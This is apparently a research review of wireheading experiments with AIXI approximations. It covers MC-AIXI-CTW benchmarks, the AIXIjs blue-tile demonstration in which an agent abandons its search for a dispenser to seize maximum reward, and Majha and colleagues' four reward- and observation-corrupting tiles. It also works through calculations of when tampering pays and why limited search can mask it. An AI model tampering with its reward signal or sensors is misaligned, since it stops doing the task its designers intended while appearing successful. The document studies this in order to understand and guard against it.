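| 4×4 Grid | Find the bottom right corner, with no useful observations | 0.24 | 25,000 | 500 |
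| TicTacToe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 0.60 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit of repeating a winning rock | 0.25 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn Poker | Play a three-card poker game against a strong fixed strategy | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 250 |

The rewards use different scales, so scores can't be compared across rows. In Kuhn Poker, the best possible average is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056, which matches the agent's score after rounding. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems. Moves took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds on a 2010 workstation.

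The tiger problems come closest to testing patience. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points and opening the right one earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time, so a good player listens before opening a door. In Extended Tiger the right door earns 30, but the agent must sit to listen and stand to open a door. A simpler planner, which averaged random futures for each possible first move without building a search tree, scored −0.97 on this problem, compared with 3.97 for ρUCT. On most of the other problems the simpler planner did about as well as ρUCT. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems, where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. High scores on such problems are therefore weak evidence that the agent could carry out a long plan of any kind, including a plan to tamper.

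Pacman was the hardest problem, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent did not know the layout of the maze, and it could see ghosts only in its direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. The best possible score is unknown.

### Could any action alter the reward?

In all nine problems, the agent sends its encoded action to an environment program, which updates the game, calculates the reward and sends it back. No action changes how the program calculates the reward.

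In the mazes, the agent can only move, and its reward depends on where it moves and what it bumps into. In the tiger problems, listening gives unreliable information about the tiger, but the reward for opening a door is always correct. In the board and card games, the closest the agent can come to cheating is playing on an occupied square in TicTacToe, which loses it 3 points. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, exploiting the opponent's weakness is the intended task. In Pacman, a power pill changes what the agent can do to ghosts but not the scoring rules.

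In the benchmark runs, the observed reward and the intended reward are the same at every step. An agent that would wirehead at the first chance and an agent that never would could therefore produce identical scores. The runs provide no evidence about whether an agent would wirehead, and they are not evidence that it is safe.

There appears to be no published run of MC-AIXI-CTW, or of any reimplementation, with a delusion box or another way to tamper with reward. sgkasselau's *pyaixi* reimplements the agent in Python and accepts user-written environments. Another reimplementation, *mc aixi ctw*, offers a coin-flipping game and five of the original problems. A third, a 2019 student project at the Australian National University also named *mc aixi ctw*, tested the agent on various games.

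A crude form of Ring and Orseau's delusion box would be easy to add to the 4×4 Grid as one extra action bit that makes the reward read 1 whenever the agent sets it. Random exploration would set the bit about half the time at first. After ten uses, a KT estimate for that context would put the chance of reward above 95%, and even a one-step search would find the benefit. The agent would very probably learn to set the bit on every move. Its position in the grid would then not affect its reward, so it would have no reason to look for the corner.

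This is only what the algorithm implies, and a real run could turn out differently. The experiment would still be worth running because MC-AIXI-CTW starts without a model of its environment. The agent would have to learn the effect of tampering from experience, which is part of what the theory predicts an ideal agent would do.

### Logical features and an epidemic

Later researchers have changed both the agent's predictive model and its planner. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) introduces Φ-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the most recent bits in the context trees with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the infection rate has passed some level. A selection step starts with a large set of such questions and keeps those whose answers best predict reward. The agent still plans with ρUCT.

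The main test was to control an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, built from records of email contacts. People were ranked by how central they were in the network. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate one of five equal bands of this ranking, or quarantine anywhere from the most central fifth to the whole network. The agent lost points for every positive test and for the action it took. If it ended the epidemic, it received 2 points per person, or 2,266 in all.

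In this benchmark, the agent loses reward for positive tests, although the designers' goal is to reduce infections. A real health agency could improve its figures by testing fewer people, but none of the agent's 11 actions affect who gets tested.

Adding a twelfth action that stopped all testing would turn the epidemic into a test of wireheading. The action would have been tempting in the runs where the agent lost 10 points for each positive test and 1 point per person for each step of quarantine. But the final bonus depended on actual infections, so an agent that only hid them could miss it. The agent's method of selecting questions would probably help it notice the opportunity, provided that one of the available questions revealed whether testing had stopped.

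In one experiment, the agent never learned that vaccinating a person more than twice had no further benefit, so it went on vaccinating. Yang-Zhao and colleagues point out that the available questions did not contain enough information to reveal the limit. An agent could miss a way of tampering for the same reason. The researchers also compared the agent's learning with that of two other methods on four simpler problems, but did not examine tampering in those tests.

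### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI spends most of its effort on working out what it would do on every future turn. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI, which predicts this instead. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and updates the weights by watching its own actions. It then picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts, in the mixture of environments ξ. Each choice is a small improvement on its predicted behavior, and the prediction then catches up with the improvement. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, given some assumptions about its policy. If those hold, it should eventually be about as good as AIXI at getting reward, including from a tampered source.

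The experimental version differs from MC-AIXI-CTW only in its rollouts, where it draws actions from a second CTW model, trained on the agent's own past choices, instead of picking them at random. Veness and colleagues had already tried something similar in preliminary tests. Catt and colleagues ran both agents on five of the old problems for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per move. By the end, the self-predicting agent averaged higher than the original in the 4×4 Grid (0.24 against 0.0), the Cheese Maze (1.08 against −1.0), and Tiger (0.5 against −0.29). There was no significant difference in the other two problems. The original agent can also solve these problems, but it needs more computation and experience.

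None of the five problems allows tampering. If one did, self-prediction could matter because it makes the agent's imagined futures resemble its own past. An agent that had already tampered would tend to imagine doing so again, while one that never had would rarely imagine it beyond the first few moves of a simulation. Self-prediction might therefore delay the discovery of wireheading and then strengthen the habit. Catt and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could study the agent's model of itself separately from its model of the world, but they don't test whether this would reveal an intention to tamper.

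*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* later added a regularization term to Self-AIXI's objective. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments in which an agent could tamper with its reward.

### An agent without a world model

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the model of the environment altogether. Their agent, AIQI, learns from the rewards that followed earlier actions to predict directly the total reward over the next *H* steps for each action it could take now. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chooses at random. Kim and Lee proved that such an agent can get as close as desired to optimal behavior in the long run if its class of predictors includes the true one. They also proved convergence for a version of Self-AIXI with occasional random moves, without the most awkward of the earlier assumptions.

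The runnable version, AIQI-CTW, predicts with context trees. Kim and Lee compared it with the PyAIXI version of MC-AIXI-CTW on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, running each experiment eight times. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three. It makes decisions much faster because it does no search. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per move in the grid, compared with 500 in the original tests.

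Again, the agents had no way to tamper, but one of the proofs suggests how AIQI might respond to an opportunity to tamper that takes several steps. In a task divided into short episodes, taking action 1 at every step of an episode might pay 1 point. Starting with action 1 and then deviating pays nothing, and starting with any other action pays a small but certain amount, δ. If the agent learns from the records of someone who, after starting with action 1, completes the sequence with a probability of only δ/2, it will correctly conclude that starting this way has been worth half as much as the safe choice. AIQI will then avoid action 1, except in its random moves, even though it could have completed the sequence itself.

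Tampering could easily require several steps that are useless on their own before a large payoff. An agent with a good model and a long enough search could plan the whole sequence without ever having completed it. AIQI would first need enough experience of completing it. Because AIQI is guaranteed to become near-optimal, random exploration should eventually provide this experience when it learns from its own actions, but the guarantee does not bound how long this takes. A model-free agent might therefore have an opportunity to tamper for a long time before taking it.

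Other recent work has mostly made these agents faster and easier to use. In January, *Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) introduced Infotheory, a software library with a Monte Carlo version of AIXI and a choice of prediction methods. In March, *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) announced the addition of AIQI and a larger model class. Its benchmarks compare speed and memory use with PyAIXI and the original program, so they don't address wireheading either.

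AIXIjs is the main source for runs in which an approximation of AIXI could take control of its reward signal. According to the AIXIjs demonstration page *Monte Carlo AIXI*, its maze models contain much more domain knowledge than context trees do.

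## The AIXIjs demonstration of an agent taking a self-modification tile

In 2016, Aslanides gave an agent called AIξ an easy way to take control of its reward signal, a blue square in a maze, and the agent used it. AIξ is a runnable relative of AIXI that divides its belief among a fixed list of candidate environments. Aslanides's thesis covers the demonstration in a paragraph and a pair of screenshots. The demonstration also comes with AIXIjs, so anyone who runs the program can repeat it and change the settings.

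### The maze and the blue tile

Apart from the blue tile, Aslanides describes the maze as a normal one. Most of his other experiments used a ten-by-ten board with a single dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves to a neighboring square or stays where it is. These are the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The dispenser pays out (75% of the steps spent on it) | +100 |
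| The dispenser fails to pay out | −1 |
| The agent moves to an empty square or waits on one | −1 |
| The agent walks into a wall | −5 |
| Anything at all, once the agent has stepped on the blue tile | About 9 × 10¹⁵ |

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 conference paper by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter about the same program, gives the wall penalty as −10. The difference hardly matters here, because no good plan involves walking into walls.

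The tile's reward is 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991, the largest whole number that JavaScript, the language of AIXIjs, treats as safe for exact arithmetic. Aslanides rounds it to 10¹⁶. An agent sitting on the dispenser would need about 120 trillion steps to earn as much as the tile gives in one step. At about 20 steps per second, the speed of AIXIjs on a desktop computer at the time, that would take around 190,000 years.

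In the program, the self-modification tile changes the environment rather than the agent, despite its name and Aslanides's description of the agent as modifying its own sensors. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) explain in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that the tile replaces the routine that generates observations and rewards with one that always returns the maximum reward. The agent's beliefs, planner and decision rule work as before, so AIξ is still a dualistic agent, and the tile is part of its environment.

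### What the agent did

The agent began by looking for the dispenser. Stepping on a square once without getting a reward doesn't rule that square out, because the dispenser gives no reward a quarter of the time. After four unrewarded steps on the same square, the agent is more than 99% sure that the dispenser is somewhere else. A single reward ends the search, since the agent knows that the maze has only one dispenser.

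The agent had not yet found the dispenser when its search brought it within six steps of the blue tile, the limit of its planning horizon. It stopped looking for the dispenser and walked straight to the tile. From then on it received the maximum reward whatever it did, which AIXIjs shows by redrawing the maze in yellow and black. Aslanides writes that the agent lost interest in doing anything useful, "as every action is bliss."

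After AIξ stepped on the tile, all five actions were equally good. AIXIjs breaks such ties at random, so the agent should wander around the maze rather than stand still. In another of Aslanides's experiments, an agent that valued only information wandered in much the same way once it had nothing left to learn. AIξ might cross the dispenser, but only by accident. It also had no reason to guard the new signal, because nothing in the maze could interrupt it.

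AIXIjs also plots the agent's average reward, the measure Aslanides uses to compare reward-seeking agents. A run that ends on the blue tile would look like an enormous success on that plot. An experimenter would have to watch the maze or separately count the dispenser's payouts to see that anything had gone wrong.

Aslanides averaged most of his other results over 50 runs, but for this demonstration he does not report the number of runs or how often the agent reached the tile. The screenshots show that the behavior can occur, but not that it is reliable. Measuring the rate should be fairly easy, because according to Aslanides's instructions for the code, AIXIjs includes a function that repeats a demonstration with chosen settings and saves the results.

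### What the agent already knew

The agent probably knew about the tile from the start but planned too few steps ahead to go to it, although it seems to discover the tile partway through the run.

The agent could not have recognized the blue tile by sight. Its observations show only neighboring walls, so the tile looks like an empty square even from next to it. The color is there for human viewers. To walk straight to the tile from six steps away without ever having stepped on it, the agent needed a model that already included the tile's position and effect.

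The way AIXIjs builds its usual model class supports the same conclusion. The program makes a copy of the maze for each possible dispenser location and initially gives the copies equal weight. The agent predicts the future by running these copies forward. If they contain the blue tile, a simulated step onto it switches the copy to maximum reward, just as a real step does in the actual maze.

Aslanides does not say in his account of the demonstration that every candidate maze contains the blue tile, but his other assumptions imply it. On the program's introductory page, he assumes that the true environment is among the candidates. The true maze had a blue tile, so at least one candidate did too. If the candidates differed only in the dispenser's location, the others should have had the tile as well. Majha and colleagues, who later extended the program, also write that the agent initially knows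 every square except the dispenser's.

The agent may not begin completely certain about the blue tile. Taken literally, the procedure in the thesis would also produce one candidate in which the dispenser replaces that tile. On a board with a hundred candidates, the agent would then begin about 99% certain, which would make no practical difference to its choice.

AIξ did not have to learn where its reward came from or what the tile would do, because the programmer had apparently supplied both facts. The demonstration therefore did not test the prediction that an agent will infer its reward channel from experience.

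The context trees of MC-AIXI-CTW would have made a harder test, because an agent that uses them starts without a map. Aslanides decided against them because he wanted agents that could learn a maze within about a hundred steps, and context trees learn too slowly for that. The conclusion of his thesis lists a context-tree model class among the parts of AIXIjs still to be finished.

He built a second model that starts with less knowledge. It treats each square separately, and the agent learns by exploring whether each one is empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. The model has no category for a square that changes the reward everywhere else, so the agent would have no reason to seek out a blue tile. If it stepped on one by chance, it could at best interpret the result as an unusual arrangement of dispensers.

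### What the tile is worth over six steps

A small calculation shows why an agent with this map goes to the tile, and how much depends on the size of the reward. Suppose that the agent has already found the dispenser and is standing next to it. It looks six steps ahead and gives all six equal weight. On the dispenser, it expects

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 74.75$$

per step. The step onto the dispenser can already pay, so going there and staying is worth 6 × 74.75 = 448.5.

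Now suppose that the blue tile is *d* steps away and gives a reward of *R* per step, starting with the step onto it. The agent pays 1 for each of the *d* − 1 moves before that and collects *R* for the rest of the six steps:

$$V(d) = -(d - 1) + (7 - d)\,R$$

The table compares the real tile with a milder one that gives 100 per step, the same as a dispenser that never fails.

| Steps to the tile | Value with the real reward | Value with a reward of 100 |
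|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 600 |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 499 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 398 |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 297 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 196 |
| 6 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 95 |
| 7 | −6 | −6 |

The real tile is worth more than the dispenser's 448.5 when the agent is within six steps of it. At seven steps, the tile is worth no more than walking through empty squares, however large *R* is, because the reward would arrive beyond the agent's planning horizon. This is why the agent in the demonstration could know about a reward of nine quadrillion and still spend its time looking for a dispenser that gave 100.

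The milder tile is worth the trip only from one or two steps away. At three steps it offers 398, so the agent stays with the dispenser, even though the tile would pay more forever after. An agent that planned further ahead would go. For a horizon of *m* steps, the milder tile wins when

$$m > 4(d - 1)$$

The agent therefore needs a horizon of at least 9 to prefer going to a tile three steps away. With a horizon of exactly 8, both plans are worth 598. For a tile 18 steps away, the distance between opposite corners of an empty ten-by-ten board, it needs a horizon of at least 69. These thresholds follow the theoretical condition, *d* < *m*(1 − r̄), with r̄ = 0.75, except that the agent already receives the higher reward on the step that reaches the tile.

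Aslanides's experiments also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. This lowers the dispenser's value to about 437 and the milder tile's value to about 484 at two steps and 384 at three, so the agent's choices stay the same.

The size of the reward also determines how sure the agent must be that the tile works. Suppose a tile three steps away might be an ordinary empty square. If the agent goes there and finds nothing, it gets −6 over the six steps instead of 448.5. With the real reward, the trip is still worth making if the tile has more than about a 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of working, or one in 80 trillion.

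The agent needs much more confidence to choose the milder tile. If that tile is two steps away, on the opposite side from the dispenser, the agent should go to it only if it is at least 86% sure that the tile works. Ring and Orseau's threshold for the delusion box, 1/(2 − r̄), gives 80% when honest work yields three-quarters of the maximum reward. They assume that rewards can't exceed 1, which limits how much tampering can improve on honest work. The blue tile has no comparable limit, so the agent's decision is much easier than the one they studied.

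But the agent in the screenshots had not yet found the dispenser, so it had less reward to give up by going to the tile. Suppose 60 squares were still equally likely to hold the dispenser. Even if the agent could check a new square at every step and recognized the dispenser as soon as it stepped on it, six steps of searching would be worth only about 20. The milder tile is worth 95 even at the edge of the horizon, so a reward of 100 per step would probably have been enough to draw the agent away from its search. The enormous number matters more for an agent that has already found the dispenser and would have to leave it.

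### Whether 600 simulated futures are enough

These values were calculated exactly, but AIξ estimates them with ρUCT, which samples a limited number of futures. Aslanides typically used 600 per move. The agent can act on the tile only if some of those futures reach it.

A tile three steps away is easy to find. With five possible actions, a random sequence has a 1 in 125 chance of starting with the right three moves, so 600 random futures would include at least one success more than 99% of the time. If the tile is six steps down a corridor, only one of the 15,625 possible six-move sequences reaches it, and 600 random futures would include that sequence about 4% of the time. On open ground, a tile three squares across and three down can be reached by 20 different six-move routes, which raises the chance to about 54%.

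The agent gets another 600 simulations at each step and often keeps the useful part of its previous search, so it might miss the tile from six steps away and find it from five or four. Majha and colleagues later noticed that their agents sometimes missed chances to wirehead, which they attributed to limited computing power. The lack of a reported success rate matters because a run in which the agent walked past the tile would also be compatible with the theory.

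Aslanides's other planning experiments give some idea of how reliable the search is. He tested AIμ, which already knows where the dispenser is, with different numbers of simulated futures. With very few, it never reached the dispenser. He concluded that about 400 was a realistic minimum, and that AIξ would need more because it is also uncertain about the maze. The usual 600 is not far above the 400 minimum.

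He also found that changing the planning horizon had little effect on performance in ordinary mazes, where even a horizon of 2 could be enough. AIξ initially believes the dispenser could be on almost any square, so there is usually a nearby square worth checking, and the agent can "follow its nose." The blue tile's value, by contrast, is all in one place, so a short horizon that hardly affects the search for a dispenser can leave the tile out of the agent's planning entirely.

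A different experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent will wait for a large reward. In Aslanides's chain environment, one action always gives 4 points immediately, while the other gives 1,000 points after the agent has chosen it for six steps in a row. Taking the small reward even once sends the agent back to the beginning. AIμ found the better plan only if its horizon was at least 6. Its success also depended on *C*, the constant that controls how widely ρUCT searches. With *C* at 0.01, the agent took the small reward. Values from 0.05 to 0.5 gave the best possible performance. At 1 and above, the agent sometimes reached the large reward but often missed it.

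The default value of *C* in the maze experiments was also 1. The two environments are too different to compare the numbers directly, but the result shows that an agent may not reliably pursue a reward even when it is within the horizon and much larger than the alternative.

The tile's reward also complicates the search because ρUCT scales its averages by the range of possible rewards. If the range includes the tile's reward, the dispenser's scaled value becomes almost zero, and the search spreads its simulations nearly evenly among ordinary plans. If the range stops at 100, a single simulated visit to the tile scores so high that the search keeps returning to the same branch. Aslanides discusses this problem for an agent that seeks out surprising observations, whose utility has no upper limit, but not for the blue tile. With either range, the agent should take the tile once it finds it, but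 the choice of range could affect how well it searches for the dispenser beforehand.

Sampling also keeps the agent from acting on tiny probabilities. An exact planner would walk three steps for a one-in-80-trillion chance of the tile's reward. AIξ instead samples imagined observations from its beliefs. Even if all 600 simulations reached the tile, the agent would have to give the tile about a 1 in 870 chance of working to have an even chance of seeing it work at least once. Below that, it would usually behave as if the tile were empty. An agent with more computing power would take more of these gambles, so sampling offers no lasting protection.

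### "Just a square with a high reward"

A skeptic could say that the blue tile is only a square with a very high reward, and that the agent went there for the same reason it would have gone to a better dispenser. If the programmer had called the tile a gold mine without changing the code, the agent would have taken the same path, and nobody would have called it wireheading.

Whether the agent's walk to the blue tile counts as wireheading does depend on what Aslanides intended the reward to measure. But the tile does more than a square with a high reward would. An agent would go to such a square and stay, because it gets the reward only while standing there. The blue tile changes the reward on every other square, so that afterwards hitting a wall gives as much reward as visiting the dispenser. The reward then no longer carries any information about the task. An observer could see the difference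 in the agent's behavior, because the agent has no reason to stay on the blue tile after stepping on it.

This doesn't fully answer the skeptic, who could imagine a gold mine that rewards the agent wherever it goes. A better reply is that the theory predicts the agent will treat the blue tile like a gold mine, because an agent that maximizes reward should treat a corrupted source like any other and choose whichever gives more reward. Aslanides makes the same point when he calls wireheading the most rational choice for a reinforcement learner "almost by definition."

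The demonstration is a useful check even though its result was expected, because the prediction concerns an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, while AIXIjs uses a six-step horizon, a few hundred sampled futures and about 6,000 lines of JavaScript. Any of these differences could have kept the agent from taking the tile. Majha and colleagues regard the demonstration as experimentally reproducing the theoretical prediction. As far as they knew, it was the only experiment before their work to test theoretical predictions about wireheading, although Everitt and Hutter had also run a toy experiment in 2016 on an agent designed to avoid wireheading.

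Aslanides's own results give a good reason to check even obvious predictions. In one experiment, he compared AIξ with two agents that ignored reward and sought unpredictable observations. The dispenser was the only unpredictable thing in the maze, so these agents tended to end up there too. They earned considerably more reward than AIξ, even though only AIξ was designed to seek reward. Aslanides had expected AIξ to do at least as well as any other Bayesian agent with the same model and starting beliefs. He increased the number of futures its planner simulated from 600 to 2,000 and got a similar result. He thought a bug in the planner was unlikely because the agents differed by only one line of code, and he left the result unexplained.

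That puzzle also makes the demonstration a slightly weaker check on the code, because the same planner chose the path to the blue tile. However, the tile's reward is so large that even a moderately inaccurate planner would choose the tile once the agent had found it. A tile that gave a reward of 100 per step would test the planner's accuracy much more strictly, particularly if the agent had already found the dispenser.

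Small demonstrations can also make the problem easier to understand. *AI Risk Demos* argues that in toy models like these, the most straightforward methods predictably lead to bad solutions, so there is no need to ask whether an AI has evil intentions. For example, AIξ has no special desire to cheat, and it goes to the blue tile because of the same calculation that would otherwise send it to the dispenser.

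## Four ways of corrupting reward, tested in AIXIjs

Stepping on the original blue tile in AIXIjs replaces the whole routine that produces the agent's observations and rewards. Majha and colleagues separated that routine into parts and built four versions of the tile, each corrupting a different part. The agent stepped on the tile in all four versions, though not every time it could.

### Causal diagrams of the reward channel

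Majha and colleagues start from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's action changes the state of the world, *s*. An observation function, *O*, turns the state into an observation, and a reward function, *R*, turns it into a reward:

$$o_t = O_t(s_t), \qquad r_t = R_t(s_t)$$

In the maze, the state includes the positions of the agent and the dispenser. *O* shows which neighboring squares are walls, and *R* returns either 100 or a small penalty. The agent updates its beliefs from what it receives and uses those beliefs to choose its next action.

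In the diagram of a dualistic agent such as AIXI, the only arrow from the action leads to the state. Majha and colleagues add arrows from the action to other parts, such as the reward function or the agent's beliefs. They call an agent with any of these extra arrows partially embedded, which places it between AIXI and a fully embedded agent.

They also distinguish a function from the signal it produces. Sticking a label over a thermometer's display replaces the signal, while recalibrating the thermometer replaces the function. Applying this distinction to both rewards and observations gives the four tiles.

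### When it pays to corrupt observations

Whether a tile pays depends on the input to the reward function. In the equations above, *R* uses the true state of the maze. It could instead use the agent's observation:

$$r_t = R_t(o_t) = R_t(O_t(s_t))$$

| What the tile replaces | If reward depends on the state | If reward depends on the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Pays | Pays |
| Reward function | Pays | Pays |
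| Observation signal | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Observation function | Doesn't pay | Pays |

Suppose *R* gives 100 for the dispenser and −1 for an empty square, and a tile makes every later observation look like the dispenser. After stepping on the tile, an agent spends six steps on empty squares. If *R* uses the true state, the agent gets −6 and gains nothing from losing sight of the maze. If *R* uses the observation, the agent gets 600.

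In the usual AIXIjs maze, reward can't depend on observations because the dispenser looks like an empty square. To test this second case, an experimenter has to give the agent observations that reveal the dispenser.

Africa and Ting later used a similar condition in their proof that manipulation benefits the agent. They call an action task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state. An action that changes observations in any other way can raise the reward without progress on the task, but only because their reward depends entirely on observations. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would classify only the reward-signal tile as wireheading. It treats tampering with sensors as a consequence of partial observability, which can affect even an agent that isn't embedded.

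As long as *R* stays the same, fake observations also can't earn more than the best honest observation, which gives 100 per step in this example. A tile that produces them is therefore only as tempting to the agent as the milder, 100-point version of the blue tile. A tile that replaces the reward itself has no such limit.

### What the agents did

Majha and colleagues ran the agent in mazes ranging from 7×7 to 20×20 squares, with dispensers that paid out at random. For comparison, they show a run in a maze without a tile. With a tile, the agent wireheaded in all four variants. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to wirehead, but they did so consistently when their planning horizon was long enough.

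The paper gives no number of runs, success rates or horizon values, so "consistently" could describe five runs or five hundred. If the agent took the tile in ten out of ten runs, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it takes the tile more than 74% of the time. With fifty out of fifty, that figure would be 94%.

Other researchers have reported such details for similar experiments. *Roger the robot :)*, a web page with a version of AIXIjs, gives the commands for another 2019 study, which specify 50 runs of 200 steps each on 10×10 and 20×20 boards, with a horizon of 6. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a different kind of learning agent with an action that tampered with its reward. The agent learned to solve a maze task in 2 of 80 training runs when that action was available, and in 71 of 80 runs from the same random starting points when it wasn't. Readers can use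 figures like these to judge how much of the difference might be due to chance.

The missing figures matter more because the mazes vary in size. In six steps, an agent in the middle of an open 7×7 board can reach any square, but on a 20×20 board it can reach at most 84 of the other 399. Larger boards also slow the search, because AIXIjs updates every candidate maze at every simulated step, and with one candidate per square, a 20×20 board has about eight times as many candidates as a 7×7 board. An experimenter with limited computing power would be tempted to reduce the horizon or the number of simulations on the large boards, where the tile can be farthest away.

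The four successes are also close to one planning test repeated four times, because the agent already has a map of everything except the dispenser and its planner handles every corruption the same way. Aslanides describes ρUCT, the planner in AIXIjs, as treating the agent's model as a black box that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. Whichever part a tile corrupts, the planner's search finds only that a certain route leads to high reward. The four variants would differ more for an agent that had to work out from experience which part had changed.

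### Why a limited search misses the tile

A simplified calculation shows how an agent can miss a tile that is already on its map. Suppose that every simulated move is a random choice among the five actions, and count only simulations that go straight to the tile. If the tile is *d* steps away and *n* shortest paths lead to it, the chance that at least one of κ simulations finds it is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{5^d}\right)^{\kappa}$$

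The table extends the earlier estimates for 600 simulations to other distances. For open ground, it uses the position with the largest number of shortest paths at each distance.

| Steps to the tile | Chance in a corridor | Shortest paths on open ground | Chance on open ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 3 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 62% | 6 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 10 | 85% |
| 6 | 4% | 20 | 54% |

Reaching a 95% chance at six steps in the corridor would take about 47,000 simulations. *AI Risk Demos* similarly argues that an agent searching in a gridworld may usually find a good strategy with 1,000 simulations but the bad one with 10,000. For the corridor tile, the formula gives a 6% chance with 1,000 simulations and 47% with 10,000. An agent could therefore appear safe until someone ran it on a faster computer.

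A longer horizon helps the agent find the tile even if the number of simulations stays the same. A simulation with a horizon of 6 has to make the right move every time, while one with a horizon of 12 can bump into walls or turn back a few times and still arrive. If the corridor extends at least three squares behind the agent, a random 12-step simulation reaches the tile about once in 150 tries. The chance that 600 simulations find the tile then rises from 4% at a horizon of 6 to 38% at 8, 82% at 10 and 98% at 12.

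The size of the original tile's reward could explain why a high enough horizon made wireheading consistent, even though Aslanides found that the horizon made little difference in ordinary mazes. He points out that accurate planning over a longer horizon requires exponentially more simulations. But with a reward that large, a single simulation that reaches the tile is enough to make that route look better than any other.

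ρUCT favors actions that it has rarely tried or that have done well, so real tree search isn't completely random. Until a simulation reaches the tile, most routes look about equally good, and the search spreads out fairly evenly. Of 600 simulations, about 120 start with each action and about five with each sequence of three actions, so the search is almost certain to find a tile three steps away. For a tile six steps away, the last three moves are still mostly random, so the chance of finding it in a corridor stays near 4%. Squares that might contain the dispenser can also draw the search toward the tile or away from it.

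The agent searches again at every step, but AIXIjs discards the previous search tree whenever the agent learned something from its last step, which happens on most steps while the agent is still looking for the dispenser. Ten separate searches from six steps away in the corridor would have about a 32% chance of finding the tile at least once.

Guided search can also do worse than random search. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) analyzes UCT, the method that ρUCT generalizes, and proves that the reward UCT loses by choosing bad branches can, in the worst case, grow as *D* − 1 nested exponentials, where *D* is the depth of the tree. The AIXIjs maze isn't built to cause this, but a tile hidden behind many unrewarding moves poses some of the same difficulty.

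### Changing beliefs instead of rewards

Majha and colleagues also describe an agent that can tamper with its own beliefs, but they did not test one. AIξ gets its reward from the maze, so changing its beliefs would not directly increase that reward. It might still change them because of the way its planner works.

In Aslanides's pseudocode, the planner draws each simulated reward from the agent's current beliefs, then updates those beliefs before simulating the next step. Suppose a programmer added an action that made the agent certain it was on the dispenser's square, and that simulations included this change in beliefs. Simulated futures that began with this action would yield an average of 74.75 points per step, or about 448 over six steps. Searching 60 remaining squares without using the action would yield only about 20 on average, so the agent would choose to change its beliefs. If its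 square were actually empty, it would then lose 1 point per step. Because a working dispenser fails a quarter of the time, no number of failures could rule out the agent's belief, and it would stay there indefinitely.

This would be a strange kind of wireheading, since the agent would end up with less reward than before. A planner that judged the action by the agent's original beliefs would avoid the mistake.

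Defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposes, does not guarantee that the agent won't wirehead, because some utility functions directly favor self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument that this approach can protect against self-delusion, but they also construct an agent with a utility function of this kind that chooses to delude itself.

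### A definition based on behavior

Majha and colleagues wanted a definition of wireheading that would apply to any agent and depend only on its behavior. For an environment *q*, they compare the policies of a dualistic agent, Π_D(*q*), with those of a partially embedded agent, Π_P(*q*). The embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one in which neither set contains all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common. Majha and colleagues say that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does, but they don't know how to tell the two apart reliably.

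Less formally, a wirehead-vulnerable agent chooses to behave differently from one that lacks access to its own internal parts. Choice matters here because if the definition compared every policy available to each agent, an extra ability could make an agent count as vulnerable even if it never used that ability.

The definition works for the blue tile, because an agent that couldn't change its reward would keep looking for the dispenser. It works less well when a change to the agent's sensors helps the designer.

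Suppose an agent stands between two corridors, each three steps long. At the end of one is a dispenser that gives the agent a reward at every step it is there. The agent's camera could show which corridor has the dispenser, but the lens is dirty. The agent has ten steps. If it guesses right, it gets eight rewards. If it guesses wrong, it has to walk back and gets only two, so guessing yields five on average. An agent that can clean its lens spends one step doing so, goes straight to the dispenser and gets seven.

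The designer wants the agent to find the dispenser, so cleaning the lens is good for both of them. But cleaning it changes the observation function and makes the agent behave differently from one that can't clean its lens, so it counts as wireheading under the behavioral definition. The agent hasn't gained control of its reward signal, though, and still gets every reward by doing the task.

Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may wrongly include cases like this. They consider an improvement to the observation function more plausible than an agent repairing its own badly written reward function, because the agent would have little reason to make that repair without a human involved. They also note that allowing an agent to improve itself makes it less predictable, but forbidding this gives up useful improvements.

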